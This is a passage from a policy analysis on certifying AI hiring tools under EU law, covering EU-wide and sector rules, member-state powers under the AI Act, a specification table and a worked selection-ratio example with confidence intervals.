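Companies will still work hardest on whatever the standard measures. That is partly the purpose of a good measure, but companies may neglect harms it does not cover. This risk is another reason to consult applicants regularly.

### Europe, the sector and the member states

Rules that make certificates comparable should be the same across Europe. These include rules for identifying the version assessed, calculating the margin of error, giving the assessor access, writing the report, deciding on reassessment and testing the assessors. None of these rules depends on a country's idea of fairness, and if they differ between countries, certificates lose much of their value outside the country where they were issued.

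Each sector needs its own standard for the measures and the groups. A hiring standard can define "qualified", while a credit standard would use loan repayment. A recruitment standard would work much like a protection profile. Under the EUCC, a laboratory first checks that a profile is complete, consistent and effective, and a public body then certifies it or approves its certification. National equality bodies could help review a profile for hiring tools in the same way.

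A pass mark for selling the tool should come from EU legislators, or from the Commission through common specifications. A member state that set its own would probably breach the AI Act, which is meant to let compliant systems move freely within the EU. But Article 2(11) of the Act allows national rules that protect workers better when employers use AI. Spain might therefore be able to ban employers from using a tool with a ratio below 0.80, even though the company could legally sell it there. It is unclear whether Article 2(11) covers people who are only applying for a job.

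Member states also set much of the surrounding law, such as the rights of works councils and how far employers may favour an underrepresented group. National rules on collecting ethnic data differ too. France restricts this collection, so an assessor there may be unable to run a test that is routine elsewhere.

### A specification for a hiring tool

The table shows these items together for a tool that ranks job applicants. The last column marks the choices somebody still has to make.

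| Item | Requirement | Set by | Unresolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object and version | Identify every component up to the shortlist and store an exact copy | EU | How to cover a language model from another company |
| Use and groups | Name the professions and countries, and list each protected group as tested or not tested | Sector | Which combinations of groups to include |
| Measures | Report selection rates for all and for qualified applicants, and the share of selected applicants who are qualified, by type of position | Sector | Who counts as qualified |
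| Sample | Register tests in advance and give a 95% interval for every result | EU | The widest acceptable interval, and what small employers should do |
| Pass mark | Publish the results until a public authority sets one | EU; member states for employers' use | The number, and the measure it applies to |
| Access | Let the assessor run the tool on unseen applications and examine training data and employers' results | EU | How to make employers cooperate |
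| Competence | Include experts in statistics and discrimination law, and complete an observed pilot | EU, with sector additions | Who supervises voluntary certifiers |
| Consultation | Ask affected people about harms and answer each concern in writing | Sector; member states for works councils | Who speaks for rejected applicants, and who pays them |
| Report | Print the core results, sample, version and date on the certificate, and publish a full report | EU | How much the company may keep secret |
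| Reassessment | Rerun the core tests after every retraining, and call the assessor after a large change or a serious incident | EU, with sector limits | How large a change has to be, and when the certificate expires |
| Tests of assessors | Examine a reference tool with planted faults at regular intervals | EU | Who builds it, and what score an assessor needs |

For the tool that shortlisted 30% of 500 men and 21% of 500 women, the certificate would then report a ratio of 0.70, with a 95% interval from about 0.56 to 0.87, and equal selection rates for qualified men and women. The assessor would have to add that the test was too small to show whether the true ratio is below 0.80. At the same selection rates, the company would need about 1,300 men and 1,300 women to find out.
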